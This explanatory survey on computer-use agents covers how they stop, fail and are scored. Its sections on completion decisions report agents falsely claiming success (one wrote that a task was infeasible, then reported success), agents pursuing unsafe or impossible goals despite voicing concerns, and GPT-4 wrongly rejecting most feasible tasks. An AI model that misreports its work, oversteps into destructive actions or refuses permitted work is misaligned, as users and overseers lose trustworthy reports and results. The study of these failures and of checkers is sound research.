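Li and colleagues tested the agent, based on Google's PaLM 2, on 43 MiniWoB++ tasks, with 25 variants of each. On the 20 tasks that needed several actions on one screen, it succeeded 94.0% of the time on the first trial and 96.2% with up to three trials. It did not look at the page between planned actions, so checking after every click is less important when the page is predictable. Results varied much more on tasks that spanned several screens.

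| Task | One trial | Up to three | Up to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 20% | 64% | 72% |
| Tabs, hard version | 32% | 56% | 64% |
| Menu | 36% | 72% | 76% |
| Autocomplete | 72% | 96% | 96% |
| Social media | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Folder tree | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The largest gains came on tasks that required exploration. Opening the wrong tab rules it out, so the agent starts the second trial with better information than it had in the first. On the social media task, the agent still failed the same number of variants after five trials.

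The method also did not prevent some loops. The harness could block clicks but not typed text or special keys, and prompting the model to avoid those inputs did not help in early tests. The agent could therefore alternate between two wrong entries. In rare cases, erasing the later corrections also removed the record of a failed path, and the agent took it again.

Unlike a real online shop, MiniWoB++ reported whether the whole task had failed and let the agent start again from a clean page.

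### When criticism helps

On a live site, a person or a program has to notice the mistake during the attempt, preferably before the agent takes an action that cannot be undone. Lee, Khan and colleagues compared several critics on web, phone and Windows tasks. The critic examined each proposed action before the harness executed it, and the agent could revise the action. The table gives the average success rates.

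| Critic | Agent: Qwen3-VL-32B | Agent: Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, prompted | 32.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted | 29.2% | 39.9% |
| GUI-Critic-R1, trained for phones | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| The study's own critic, trained from Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.3% | 50.4% |

Qwen3-VL-32B reviewing its own actions, the closest case to plain self-criticism, gained 1.5 points on average but lost 2 points on the Windows tasks. The study's own critic is a much smaller model, but it was trained on 52,000 examples and received better evidence. The harness drew a red X on the screenshot where the agent proposed to click, and the critic had to identify what was under it. The researchers hid the agent's stated intention in 30% of the training examples for this check, so that the critic could not approve a bad click just because the intention sounded sensible.

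This critic also supplied the summary of past achievements, so the table cannot separate the effect of the criticism from that of the summary. Criticism can also make a good agent worse. In the same table, GUI-Critic-R1 lowered Gemini's success rate by more than 5 points, probably because it introduced errors by rejecting correct actions.

Other harnesses check specifically for loops. *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) escalates in three stages. If the same action produces no visible change twice, the agent must switch to another method, such as a keyboard shortcut instead of a click. If the same screen appears three times, the agent must change its overall strategy. Finally, a separate model call reviews the recent trajectory and can forbid the repeated action. In *CANDID* (2026), a separate model call must confirm that the agent is making no progress before recovery begins, to avoid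 interrupting the agent when a page is merely slow.

Han and colleagues' loop detection cut wasted steps by nearly half for models prone to loops, such as Gemini 3 Flash. But an agent that gets out of a loop must still find something that works to complete the task. Removing loop detection from the full system barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on OSWorld (71.67% to 71.63%), while removing a tool that looked up instructions for unfamiliar programs lowered it by about 1.6 points.

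### How errors add up

In a long task, an agent may build many later steps on a mistake before noticing it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measures this delay as *h* = *t*ₑ − *t*ᵣ, where *t*ᵣ is the step that caused the failure and *t*ₑ is the step at which the agent first recognizes it. If the agent never recognizes the failure, *h* is undefined. In the notebook order, a controller that picks the wrong address at step 6 and notices on the confirmation page at step 9, after placing the order, has a delay of three steps.

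The earlier calculation for the notebook order, which multiplied the success rates of the steps, also gives a prediction for much longer tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the original benchmark's tasks, which take about 30 steps on average. If every task took exactly 30 steps and steps succeeded independently with probability *p*, then

*p*³⁰ = 0.835, so *p* ≈ 0.994.

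That is about one fatal error every 167 steps. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 took an average of 318 steps in one set of runs. At the same error rate, the model should complete about 15% of them (*p*³¹⁸ ≈ 0.15). Opus 4.8's best result was 20.6%, which looks close.

The match is partly a coincidence of how steps are counted. The 318 steps come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which took one action per turn. Opus 4.8 achieved its 20.6% in a setting that let it take several actions per turn. Using Opus 4.8's own step counts gives very different predictions.

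| Opus 4.8's setting | Steps counted | Average per task | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per turn | Actions | 190.5 | 32% | 18.5% |
| Several actions per turn | Actions | 481.8 | 6% | 20.6% |
| Several actions per turn | Turns | 103 | 54% | 20.6% |

Even with an agreed unit, using average task lengths would distort the result. If half the tasks took 100 steps and half took 536, the average would still be 318, but the same error rate would predict a 29% success rate because the short tasks would succeed much more often. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 also depend more on information that is hidden, contradictory or changing, so a single step may well be riskier than in the original benchmark.

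Errors are also not independent. When an agent clicks a dead button 20 times, all 20 clicks result from one mistake. The figure of one fatal error in 167 steps also leaves out mistakes that the agent repaired. If it repaired half its mistakes, it would be making one about every 83 steps. However, agents seem to spend little effort on repair. In *OSWorld 2.0*, detecting and fixing mistakes took up less than 7% of the activity of every model analyzed, and agents sometimes noticed a problem without correcting it.

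Results from a newer model show that scores on short tasks are a poor guide to performance on long ones. Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on the original benchmark, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), almost the same as Opus 4.8. The calculation would therefore give both models the same chance on a long task with the same number of steps. But on the OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard published by Snorkel AI, which supports the benchmark, Opus 5 completes 44.33% of the tasks, more than twice as many as Opus 4.8.

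## How the model decides that a task is finished or impossible

At every step, the model also has to decide whether to continue. OSWorld, for example, has one command for declaring a task finished (DONE) and another for declaring it impossible (FAIL). The model can get this decision wrong in four ways.

| Error | In the notebook order |
|---|---|
| Stopping with work left | The controller stops with the notebooks in the basket and no order placed |
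| Declaring a feasible task impossible | It checks one page of results and reports that the shop has no blue A5 notebooks under £5 |
| Pressing on with an impossible task | The cheapest blue A5 notebook costs £5.40, and it buys two anyway |
| Continuing after success | The shop confirms the order, and the controller orders the notebooks again |

A prompt that makes the model more likely to stop may prevent overpriced purchases and repeat orders. It may also lead the model to abandon more baskets and to report falsely, more often, that the shop has nothing suitable.

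### One sentence in WebArena's prompt

Zhou and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2023. Some of their tasks were impossible, such as finding the contact number of a shop whose website doesn't give one. Their prompt told the model to answer "N/A" if it believed a task was impossible. GPT-4 wrongly labeled 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. The researchers deleted that instruction and ran the tasks again.

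| Model and prompt | Feasible tasks completed | Impossible tasks recognized | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with the sentence | 8.63% | 77.78% | 11.70% |
| GPT-4, without it | 13.02% | 44.44% | 14.41% |
| GPT-3.5, with the sentence | 6.44% | 58.33% | 8.75% |
| GPT-3.5, without it | 6.06% | 8.33% | 6.16% |

The number of impossible tasks follows from these rates. If *u* is their share of the total, then

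8.63(1 − *u*) + 77.78*u* = 11.70, so *u* ≈ 0.044.

About 36 of the 812 tasks are infeasible. Deleting the sentence raised GPT-4's successes on the 776 feasible tasks from about 67 to 101, but lowered its correct rejections of infeasible tasks from 28 to 16.

With the same edit, GPT-3.5 succeeded on about 3 fewer feasible tasks and 18 fewer impossible ones. Without the sentence, it tended to make up answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps.

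GPT-4's gain was small compared with the about 426 feasible tasks it had wrongly called impossible, so it would probably have failed most of them even if it had tried. Its verdict was still of little use, since only 28 of the roughly 454 tasks it called impossible (6%) really were.

Keeping the sentence would raise GPT-4's overall success rate if more than about 12% of the tasks were impossible. This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they rarely are. A customer might well prefer several needless refusals to one parcel sent to the wrong address.

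The students who attempted a sample of the tasks, with largely the same instructions as the models, recognized every impossible task and completed 77.30% of the feasible ones. Judging from their results, the sample contained only seven impossible tasks, but the instructions evidently didn't lead people to give up on half the tasks.

### Checking whether a task is possible

Newer models can gain much more from such a prompt and lose less. In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, models received a phone screenshot and an instruction and had to choose the next action. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as pressing the delete button to save a file, and others contradicted the screen, such as clicking the red button when every button was blue. GPT-5 correctly stopped in 4.4% of the self-contradictory cases and 1.1% of the cases that conflicted with the screen.

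When GPT-5 was prompted to check the instruction for conflicts first, these rates rose to 50.6% and 48.4%, and its success on feasible instructions stayed at 76.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also stopped correctly much more often, and its success on feasible instructions fell by only 2.5 points.

These were single decisions with the evidence in view, which is easier than discovering a conflict partway through a task, such as finding out midway through an order that the shop doesn't deliver to the office. The study also included 50 longer tasks in which the conflict appeared only after several steps. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped correctly in 2% of them without the extra prompt and 12% with it.

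In tests on single controls, *MEGA-GUI* (2025) found a trade-off between rejecting impossible instructions and accepting ordinary ones. Its models had to reject 54 instructions about controls that weren't on the screen and accept 510 ordinary instructions. The version that rejected the most impossible instructions rejected 78.0% of them. Another version, with different prompt wording, rejected 68.5% but had the lowest rate of wrong rejections, at 3.3%. Because ordinary instructions were so much more common, that version still made about 17 wrong rejections alongside 37 correct ones.

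A model can better judge whether a task is possible if it investigates first. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies a desktop agent that starts each task with a check in which the model can read files, inspect windows, run harmless commands and search the web, but can't change anything. On 361 OSWorld tasks, the check rejected 20 of the 27 impossible ones and none of the others.

That is about the same share of impossible tasks as GPT-4 identified in WebArena, without GPT-4's hundreds of wrong rejections. The agent used a much newer model, qwen3.7-plus, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the check. But a model that has looked through the relevant files has less need to guess whether the task is possible.

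### Pressing on regardless

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) define "blind goal-directedness" as pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 desktop tasks, 30 of each of three types. In the first type, an ordinary request turns out to be harmful, as when the file the agent has to post online contains a threat. In the second, the instruction leaves out details, and the agent has to guess or ask. In the third, the goal is contradictory or impossible.

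Nine models attempted the tasks, with a limit of 15 steps. A language model judged whether each agent had set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it had succeeded. Its judgments agreed with people's 93.75% of the time on a sample of 48 attempts.

| Model | Pursued a contradictory or impossible goal | Fully carried it out | Blindly pursued the goal, all 90 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.6% | 36.6% | 85.5% |
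| Computer-Use-Preview | 83.3% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.0% | 33.3% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 63.3% |
| Average of all nine | 87.4% | 28.9% | 80.8% |

The low rates in the middle column don't reflect caution. Nearly half of these goals could not be achieved by any means.

One task asked for a 20,000 GB swap partition (disk space used as extra memory) on a 54 GB disk. When the graphical tools failed, some agents turned to terminal commands, which sometimes left the virtual machine unable to start. Claude Sonnet 4 called the request unsafe and unrealistic, then wrote, "I should proceed with creating the swap partition as requested." Shayegani and colleagues call this kind of reasoning request-primacy.

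Claude Sonnet 4 wrote this even though its prompt had told it to pause and reflect before each step. But such prompts helped on average. The reflective prompt cut Claude Opus 4's overall rate from 63.3% to 21.1% and GPT-4.1's from 84.4% to 44.4%.

The researchers had refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced this behavior, so 80.8% is not an estimate of how often it occurs in everyday use. Newer models have also replaced all nine. Still, the results show that chat models can err in either direction when judging whether a task is possible. GPT-4 gave up on more than half of WebArena's feasible tasks when the prompt included that option, while these models tried to carry out requests that nobody could fulfil.

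### Three routes to stopping early

*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong et al., 2024) tested agents on live websites with 542 tasks adapted from Mind2Web. It marked the stages that every correct route must include, such as applying a particular filter, and counted how many each agent reached. Among the failures, it found three ways that agents came to stop too early.

An agent may come to treat part of a task as the whole. For example, if it has to reach a page and fill in a form, it may consider the task finished once it reaches the page. It may also mistake an intention recorded earlier in its history for a completed action. If it can't get any further, it may lower its standard for what counts as finished.

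One task was to track a customer's rebate from Menards, an American chain of hardware shops. The instruction included the customer's name, house number and postcode. The agent reached the "Track Your Rebate" page, left the form empty and declared the task finished, explaining that "the user has been guided to the correct section for submission."

This explanation fits more than one cause. The agent had reduced the task of tracking a rebate to finding the form, but it also mentioned difficulties with the website, so it may have settled for what it could do. Pan and colleagues don't report how common each cause was. Their list also omits a simpler failure seen in WebArena-Pro, where two models found the answer but ended the attempt without sending it.

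Pan and colleagues also tried using a second model call to judge when the task was finished. On 130 tasks, GPT-4 completed 22 without a judge and 18 with GPT-4 as the judge. Giving the judge completion criteria derived from human annotations raised the average share of stages reached from 46.9% to 52.3%, but the agent fully completed only 16 tasks. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Pan and colleagues blame overconfident judgments and the poor feedback that built up in the agent's memory.

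### What a report of success is worth

Kumar and colleagues compared their agent's reports with the actual results. The agent fully solved 290 of the 361 tasks. In the 71 it failed, it claimed success 64 times and ran out of steps six times, and a content filter stopped it once. It had a command for reporting failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls.

In all, the agent claimed success 331 times and was right 267 times, or 80.7%. It solved 80.3% of the tasks, so a user learned almost nothing from its claim of success. Claims by UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a weaker agent, were a little more informative. It solved 32.1% of the same tasks, and 44.9% of its claims of success were right.

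The agent's reasoning often revealed more than its final report. In one failed attempt it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then reported success. Phrases about changing approach or going in circles appeared in 83% of failed attempts and 45% of successful ones, partly because the failed attempts were 2.4 times as long.

In another 23 successful attempts, the agent never claimed success. Of these, 20 were probably the impossible tasks that the initial check correctly rejected. That would leave about three in which the agent may have kept working after it had finished, so this seems to have been rare for this agent.

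Other models follow the same pattern. In tests by Han and colleagues without a separate checker, 95.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on OSWorld and 91.9% of Gemini 3 Flash's ended in a false report of completion.

Coding agents are overconfident too, although they mostly work with text. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared the agents' estimates of their chances of success with the results. The three models succeeded on 22% to 35% of tasks, and all of them overestimated their chances, both before starting and after finishing. In one example, the estimate was 72% before the agent had written any code, and a separate agent monitoring the work estimated 78% partway through, so a fresh model call doesn't necessarily give a more skeptical estimate.

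### Separate checkers

Han and colleagues built a checker into the agent's loop. At the start, the model turns the instruction into a list of conditions that should be visible on the screen at the end. When it considers all of them met, a separate call to the same model reviews the original instruction, the current screen and the recent steps. The check passes only if this call finds visible evidence for every condition, including confirmation that the agent has saved or sent anything it was supposed to. If the check fails, the output describes what is missing and the agent continues.

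In one task, the agent had to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. It changed one master slide, the template that sets the look of other slides, and reported that it had finished. The checker objected that the number was still gray and the file unsaved. The agent looked up the procedure, found a second master slide, changed that too and reported completion again. The checker rejected the second report because the agent still hadn't saved the file, then accepted the third.

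The checker reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's false reports from 105 to 91 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 102 to 100. With the checker, 91.9% of Sonnet's failures and 86.2% of Gemini's still ended in a false report. When the limit was 100 steps, the checker raised Sonnet's success rate by 2.9 points and Gemini's by 1.4. When the limit was 50, it lowered Gemini's from 66.0% to 63.1%, possibly because checking used steps the agent needed for the task.

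A checker that relies only on the screen can make the same mistake as the agent. An unsaved presentation looks like a saved one, apart from small signs in the window. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of judging 120 completed attempts against the same checklists. The verdicts of a program that read the application's state matched people's on 113 attempts, while a language model's matched on 95. But somebody has to write such a program for each task, and no shop will let a customer's controller query its database. For the notebook order, the nearest equivalent would be to open the shop's "My orders" page and read the quantity and address.

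*VeriCUA* (2026) measured how often checkers accept failed attempts. On OSWorld, a model that judged from images accepted 27.9% of them, and checks written automatically by a model accepted 25.9%. VeriCUA's own checker explores the application before writing its checks, and it can return no verdict when the evidence is inconclusive. It wrongly accepted fewer attempts than the others in all three test environments. In one of these, a set of scientific software tasks, its rate was about a quarter of the rate for automatically written checks.

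Better use of screenshots also helps. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for finished attempts at web tasks. It writes its criteria from the instruction alone, so the agent's behavior can't influence them. It then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's account, the screenshot takes precedence. A further pass looks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an extra warranty in the basket.

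This checker wrongly accepted 1% to 8% of failed attempts, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge, another model-based judge. WebVoyager's judge reads the agent's final answer but not its full list of actions, so it is more likely to accept a confident false report.

Rosset and colleagues grade how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted. If a customer asks for notebooks that are sold out, the agent loses no marks for its work, even though the customer gets nothing. The agent does lose marks if it gives up after a single failed search. Separate grades matter for judging decisions to stop because both attempts end with the same message that the order wasn't possible.

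Kumar and colleagues tried to detect failures by monitoring signs of trouble, such as long outputs, talk of changing approach and returns to earlier screens, without asking any model whether the task was done. They set the monitor's threshold to keep false alarms below 10% of successful attempts. The actual rate was 6.6%, and the monitor caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end. It caught none in tasks involving documents or the media player, where the agent tended to make a quick mistake and confidently report success. It would probably miss an order sent to the wrong address for the same reason.

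### Why models report unfinished work as done

One proposed cause is chat training. Good conversational replies usually sound complete, so this training may encourage a model to write a finished-sounding message while work remains. The rebate example fits this explanation well, because guiding somebody to the right form is a good outcome in a conversation, where the other person can fill it in. Zhou and colleagues blamed dialogue training for missed details and weak exploration, but did not extend the argument to stopping.

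Agents trained specifically to operate interfaces have similar problems. More than half of UI-TARS's claims of success were false. AgentCPM-GUI, another such agent, stopped correctly in under 1% of the conflicting cases in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, whether or not it was prompted to check for conflicts. The paper suggests that training for interfaces may overemphasize producing an executable action.

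Benchmark scoring could have a similar effect. On a feasible OSWorld task, an agent that admits failure gets no more credit than one that falsely claims success. Training on such scores would do little to teach a model to admit failure, whether or not it had been trained to converse.

Prompt wording has the strongest experimental support as a cause of stopping errors, because researchers changed the prompt and kept the model the same. One sentence in the prompt accounted for many of the WebArena tasks that GPT-4 wrongly judged impossible. The experiment doesn't show why GPT-4 responded so strongly to that sentence, and training may well be part of the reason.

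Step limits explain much less, since only six of the 71 failures that Kumar and colleagues recorded reached the limit. In the study by Shayegani and colleagues, the 15-step limit may have ended some attempts before the agent recognized that the goal was impossible, but the judge looked for the agent's intention to pursue the goal, and that intention usually appears earlier.

Misread screens cause some false reports, as the gray slide number shows. Missing feedback makes these errors harder to notice. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents become more overconfident when they use tools such as web search, which returns results whether or not they are good. Code interpreters, by contrast, report some errors. Clicking is more like web search, because a click on the wrong address goes through just as a click on the right one does.

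An agent can also read every screen correctly and still be wrong about what the user wanted. In one of Kumar and colleagues' document tasks, the agent followed its plan faithfully, but the plan contained wrong assumptions about the required style. The result would have scored 0.29, while the same agent scored 0.99 when the researchers supplied the right content. The wrong assumptions are enough to explain this failure, without a misread screen or a habit of sounding finished. But misunderstanding can't explain why the agent that wrote that its task was infeasible then reported success, because its own reasoning contained the relevant information.

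Prompt wording and misread screens are therefore better-supported explanations for false reports than chat training, though they leave some unexplained. To separate the causes, researchers could have the harness give the model an accurate text description of the software's state, such as "two notebooks in basket, no order placed," just before it ends an attempt. If false reports then largely disappeared, misread screens would be the main cause. If they persisted, researchers could replace the closing message with a form on which the model marks each condition as met, unmet or unknown. A large drop in false reports would suggest that the conversational format encourages them. Han and colleagues' checker uses a similar list of conditions, but it also adds a second judge and feedback, so its results can't isolate the effect of the format.

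Testing whether chat training makes false reports more common would require two versions of one pretrained model, only one of them trained to converse. Both would then need the same interface training, so that they could follow instructions and issue commands, and would be tested with the same prompt and step limit. If the chat-trained version made more false reports at a similar success rate, that would be the first direct evidence that chat training contributes to them.

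## How failures are counted and explained

Before anyone can explain a failure, a checker has to decide that the attempt failed. The checker may be a program that inspects the software's final state, a model that reads the screenshots, or a person. The same agent's measured success rate can differ by more than 20 percentage points depending on the checker, and reviewers who agree that an attempt failed often disagree about the cause.

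### An audit of 150 recorded failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, an audit from July 2026, reviewed 150 public trajectories that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Four of the benchmarks were introduced earlier, and the fifth, AssistantBench, has agents answer research questions on the open web. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots of every trajectory. Without seeing the models' answers, two groups of people then labeled the 74 trajectories on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause, and 30 on which they had agreed. A majority vote settled disagreements between the groups. For the other 46 trajectories, the researchers used the label the models had agreed on.

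| Benchmark | Recorded failures | Real failures | Task done, checker rejected it | Broken task | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

In total, 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%). The samples for individual benchmarks are too small to rank their checkers.

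The benchmarks went wrong in different ways. All five WebArena errors came from comparing the agent's answer with a stored text. In one, the checker marked the agent's correct list of posts recommending a single book as wrong. On AssistantBench, agents ran into search engines that didn't work and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block programs. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

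If a checker passes a share *s* of attempts, and 10.7% of the attempts it fails were really successes, the corrected success rate is

*s* + 0.107(1 − *s*).

If 10.7% of reported failures are really successes, correcting for them raises a reported success rate of 30% to 37.5%, but one of 80% only to 82.1%. That share will probably grow as agents improve, because real failures become rarer while a faulty checker keeps rejecting the same tasks. The same effect probably helps explain why *WebChoreArena* found faults in more than half of the WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed. Every agent fails a broken task, so such tasks are especially likely to be in that group.

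Reviewers also need the screenshots. Without them, GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and found 8 wrongly rejected successes instead of 14. Claude Sonnet changed 13 verdicts and found 6 instead of 10.

### Passes that should have been failures

The audit sampled only attempts recorded as failures, so it cannot show how often a checker passes a failed attempt. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) examined both kinds of error: failures passed as successes and successes marked as failures. Six experts reviewed 1,302 trajectories by four models and recorded whether each had succeeded. The audit later took its 93 web trajectories from this collection.

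Precision is the share of a checker's passes that the experts also counted as successes. Recall is the share of the experts' successes that the checker passed. The benchmarks' official programs had a precision of 83.8%, so about one pass in six was wrong by the experts' standard. Their recall was 55.9%, so they missed 44% of the successes the experts counted.

These are the success rates on WebArena according to three kinds of checker.

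| Agent | Experts | Official programs | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts placed GPT-4o nine points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL, while both automatic methods placed Qwen2.5-VL ahead.

These figures also allow a rough check on the audit. Averaged over the four agents, the experts passed 38.3% of attempts and the programs passed 26.1%. On WebArena, 79.0% of the programs' passes were correct, so about 20.6% of all attempts were correct passes. Subtracting these from the experts' 38.3% leaves 17.7% of attempts that succeeded but were failed by the programs. Since the programs failed 73.9% of attempts, about 24% of their failure verdicts were wrong. The audit found that 5 of 23 were wrong on WebArena, or 21.7%. The two results come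 from different reviewers but largely the same pool of trajectories, so they are only partly independent.

Expert labels contain errors too. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 trajectories labeled as successes in AgentRewardBench, and the expert rejected 8. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. If the original labels often counted failures as successes, some of the successes that the official programs appear to have missed were actually failures.

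Newer benchmarks have similar problems. *Veritas* (2026) tested official checkers by giving them results known to be right or wrong. In Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional tasks, the checkers for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One checker for a gene analysis ignored genes the agent had wrongly listed, so extra guesses did not lower the score.

### Models as judges

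Lù and colleagues also tested 12 model judges, which tended to accept failed attempts, whereas the official programs tended to reject successful ones. No judge had a precision above 70%, meaning that experts considered at least 30% of the attempts each judge passed to be failures. The most precise judge, GPT-4o with the final accessibility tree, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%.

The judges often trusted the agent's own account. In one task, an agent was supposed to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. It added the cereal to the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Better judges now exist, including the one by Rosset and colleagues described earlier.

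The choice of judge can change the ranking. Hongliang He and colleagues ran WebVoyager with three models and had each model judge all the results. The agent based on Claude 3 Opus came first when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, with a success rate of 61.6%. It came last when the judge was GPT-4V (52.8%) or GPT-4o (55.4%).

The measured success rate also depends on how much of each attempt the judge sees. When GPT-4V judged attempts at 300 tasks, it passed 47.7% of them when shown only the last screenshot and 58.3% when shown all the screenshots. Its agreement with people rose from 75.3% to 85.3%.

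Even with a full set of screenshots, a checker may misjudge whether an attempt succeeded. *VeriCUA* describes an agent that was asked for one video and recorded three clips. Two other automatic checkers passed the attempt, but the app's stored media showed the extra clips. In a phone task, a map displayed 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent chose, and two of three judges missed it.

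### A recording or a live site

Zheng and colleagues tested their controller, SeeAct, on 90 Mind2Web tasks, both in a replay and on live websites. To pass the replay, SeeAct had to match every step of one person's recorded route. On the live sites, a person monitored SeeAct, prevented harmful actions and judged whether it had completed the task. The table also shows how many tasks would pass the replay if one wrong step were allowed.

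| Controller | Replay, no errors | Replay, one error allowed | Live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct, with a person finding the element | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |
| SeeAct, with multiple choice | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4, text only | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| FLAN-T5-XL, trained on Mind2Web | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |

SeeAct with multiple choice completed 3 tasks in the replay and 34 on the live sites. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to valid routes that differ from the recording. On a live site, a model can also correct a mistake and still complete the task. In one case, GPT-4V recognized that it had entered a phone number in the wrong format and described how to fix it. The two sets of tasks differed slightly because the researchers updated dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked, but these changes are unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference.

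FLAN-T5-XL, a small model trained on Mind2Web's recordings, did best of the three automatic controllers in the replay and worst on the live sites. It had probably learned to choose the steps that Mind2Web's annotators would choose, which raises a replay score more than it helps on a changing website. On the live sites, it also had to continue from its own mistakes. GPT-4's four-task lead over FLAN-T5-XL there could be chance, but SeeAct's 26-task lead is much too large for that.

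Live scoring can count a website's problems as the agent's, as it did in about half of the failures that *OpenWebRL* reviewed.

### Partial credit and subgoals

Many checkers give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a simple pass or fail. *RSIAgent* (2026) defines two ways of combining the scores *s*ᵢ from *N* tasks:

Partial = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, where *n* = *N*

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*

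According to *Work2Skill* (2026), OSWorld's reporting script includes partial credit but calls the result a "success rate". A published OSWorld figure can therefore be higher than the share of tasks the agent fully completed. For example, an agent that gets full marks on six of ten tasks, half marks on two and nothing on the other two has a partial score of 70 but a binary score, which counts only full marks, of 60.

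*OSWorld-Pro*, from September 2026, divides each of its 305 tasks into about nine subgoals on average, which the agent has to complete in order. A task counts as complete only if the agent achieves every subgoal that people marked as feasible. Claude Opus 5 completed 75.7% of the tasks, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld, and the open-weight model Minimax M3 completed 28.9%, compared with 75.2% on OSWorld. The tasks are also different and harder, involving 3.45 programs on average compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, so the lower scores can't be attributed to stricter scoring alone.

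Counting subgoals instead of whole tasks changes the order of the models.

| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal done | Feasible subgoals done | Steps spent per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% | 32.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 17.8 |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost the same share of tasks, but Opus 5 left more undone in the tasks it failed. It missed 14.4% of all feasible subgoals, all of them in the 24.3% of tasks it failed. If those tasks were of average length, it missed about 59% of their subgoals. The same calculation gives about 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a nine-step notebook order, Opus 5 would stop roughly at the basket, while GPT-5.6 Sol would leave out roughly the last two steps. Neither order would be completed, but a person could finish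 the second more quickly.

GPT-5.6 Sol also judged which subgoals each agent had completed. It agreed with human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. The researchers worried that it might favor itself, but were reassured when it ranked four Claude models above itself on whole tasks. However, the three GPT-5.6 models take the top three places when ranked by subgoals. They may just be better at completing subgoals. A judge from another company would help settle the question, but the other models the researchers tried did not accept hundreds of screenshots in one request.

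Whole-task scores also don't show wasted effort. Opus 5 completed every subgoal of one task, but at one point it spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal.

### Which error gets the blame

Once reviewers agree that an attempt failed, they need a rule for choosing among its errors. Here is an invented notebook order with several.

| Steps | What happens | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | The controller puts two notebooks in the basket, opens the checkout and clears the newsletter box | None |
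| 7 | It means to choose "Office" but clicks the next line, "Old office" | Grounding error |
| 8 | A notice appears that the shop doesn't deliver there, but the controller writes that the office address is set and clicks the gray "Place order" button | Missed verification |
| 9–20 | It clicks the same button 12 more times | No-op repetition |
| 21 | It tells the customer that the notebooks are on their way | False completion report |

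A reviewer who blames the most visible error would probably choose no-op repetition, which takes up more than half the attempt. One who blames the earliest decisive error would choose the grounding error at step 7, because the button would have worked with the right address.

The harness can also affect the visible symptom. With a 15-step limit, this attempt would have ended during the repeated clicks, before the false report, though the mistake at step 7 would have been the same.

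Reviewers who apply the earliest-error rule can still disagree about what "decisive" means. The wrong address was easy to correct, so another reviewer could argue that the order was lost only when the controller missed the notice at step 8. The rules also suit different purposes. A developer trying to improve clicking needs to know about step 7, while someone building a loop detector needs to know about steps 9 to 20.

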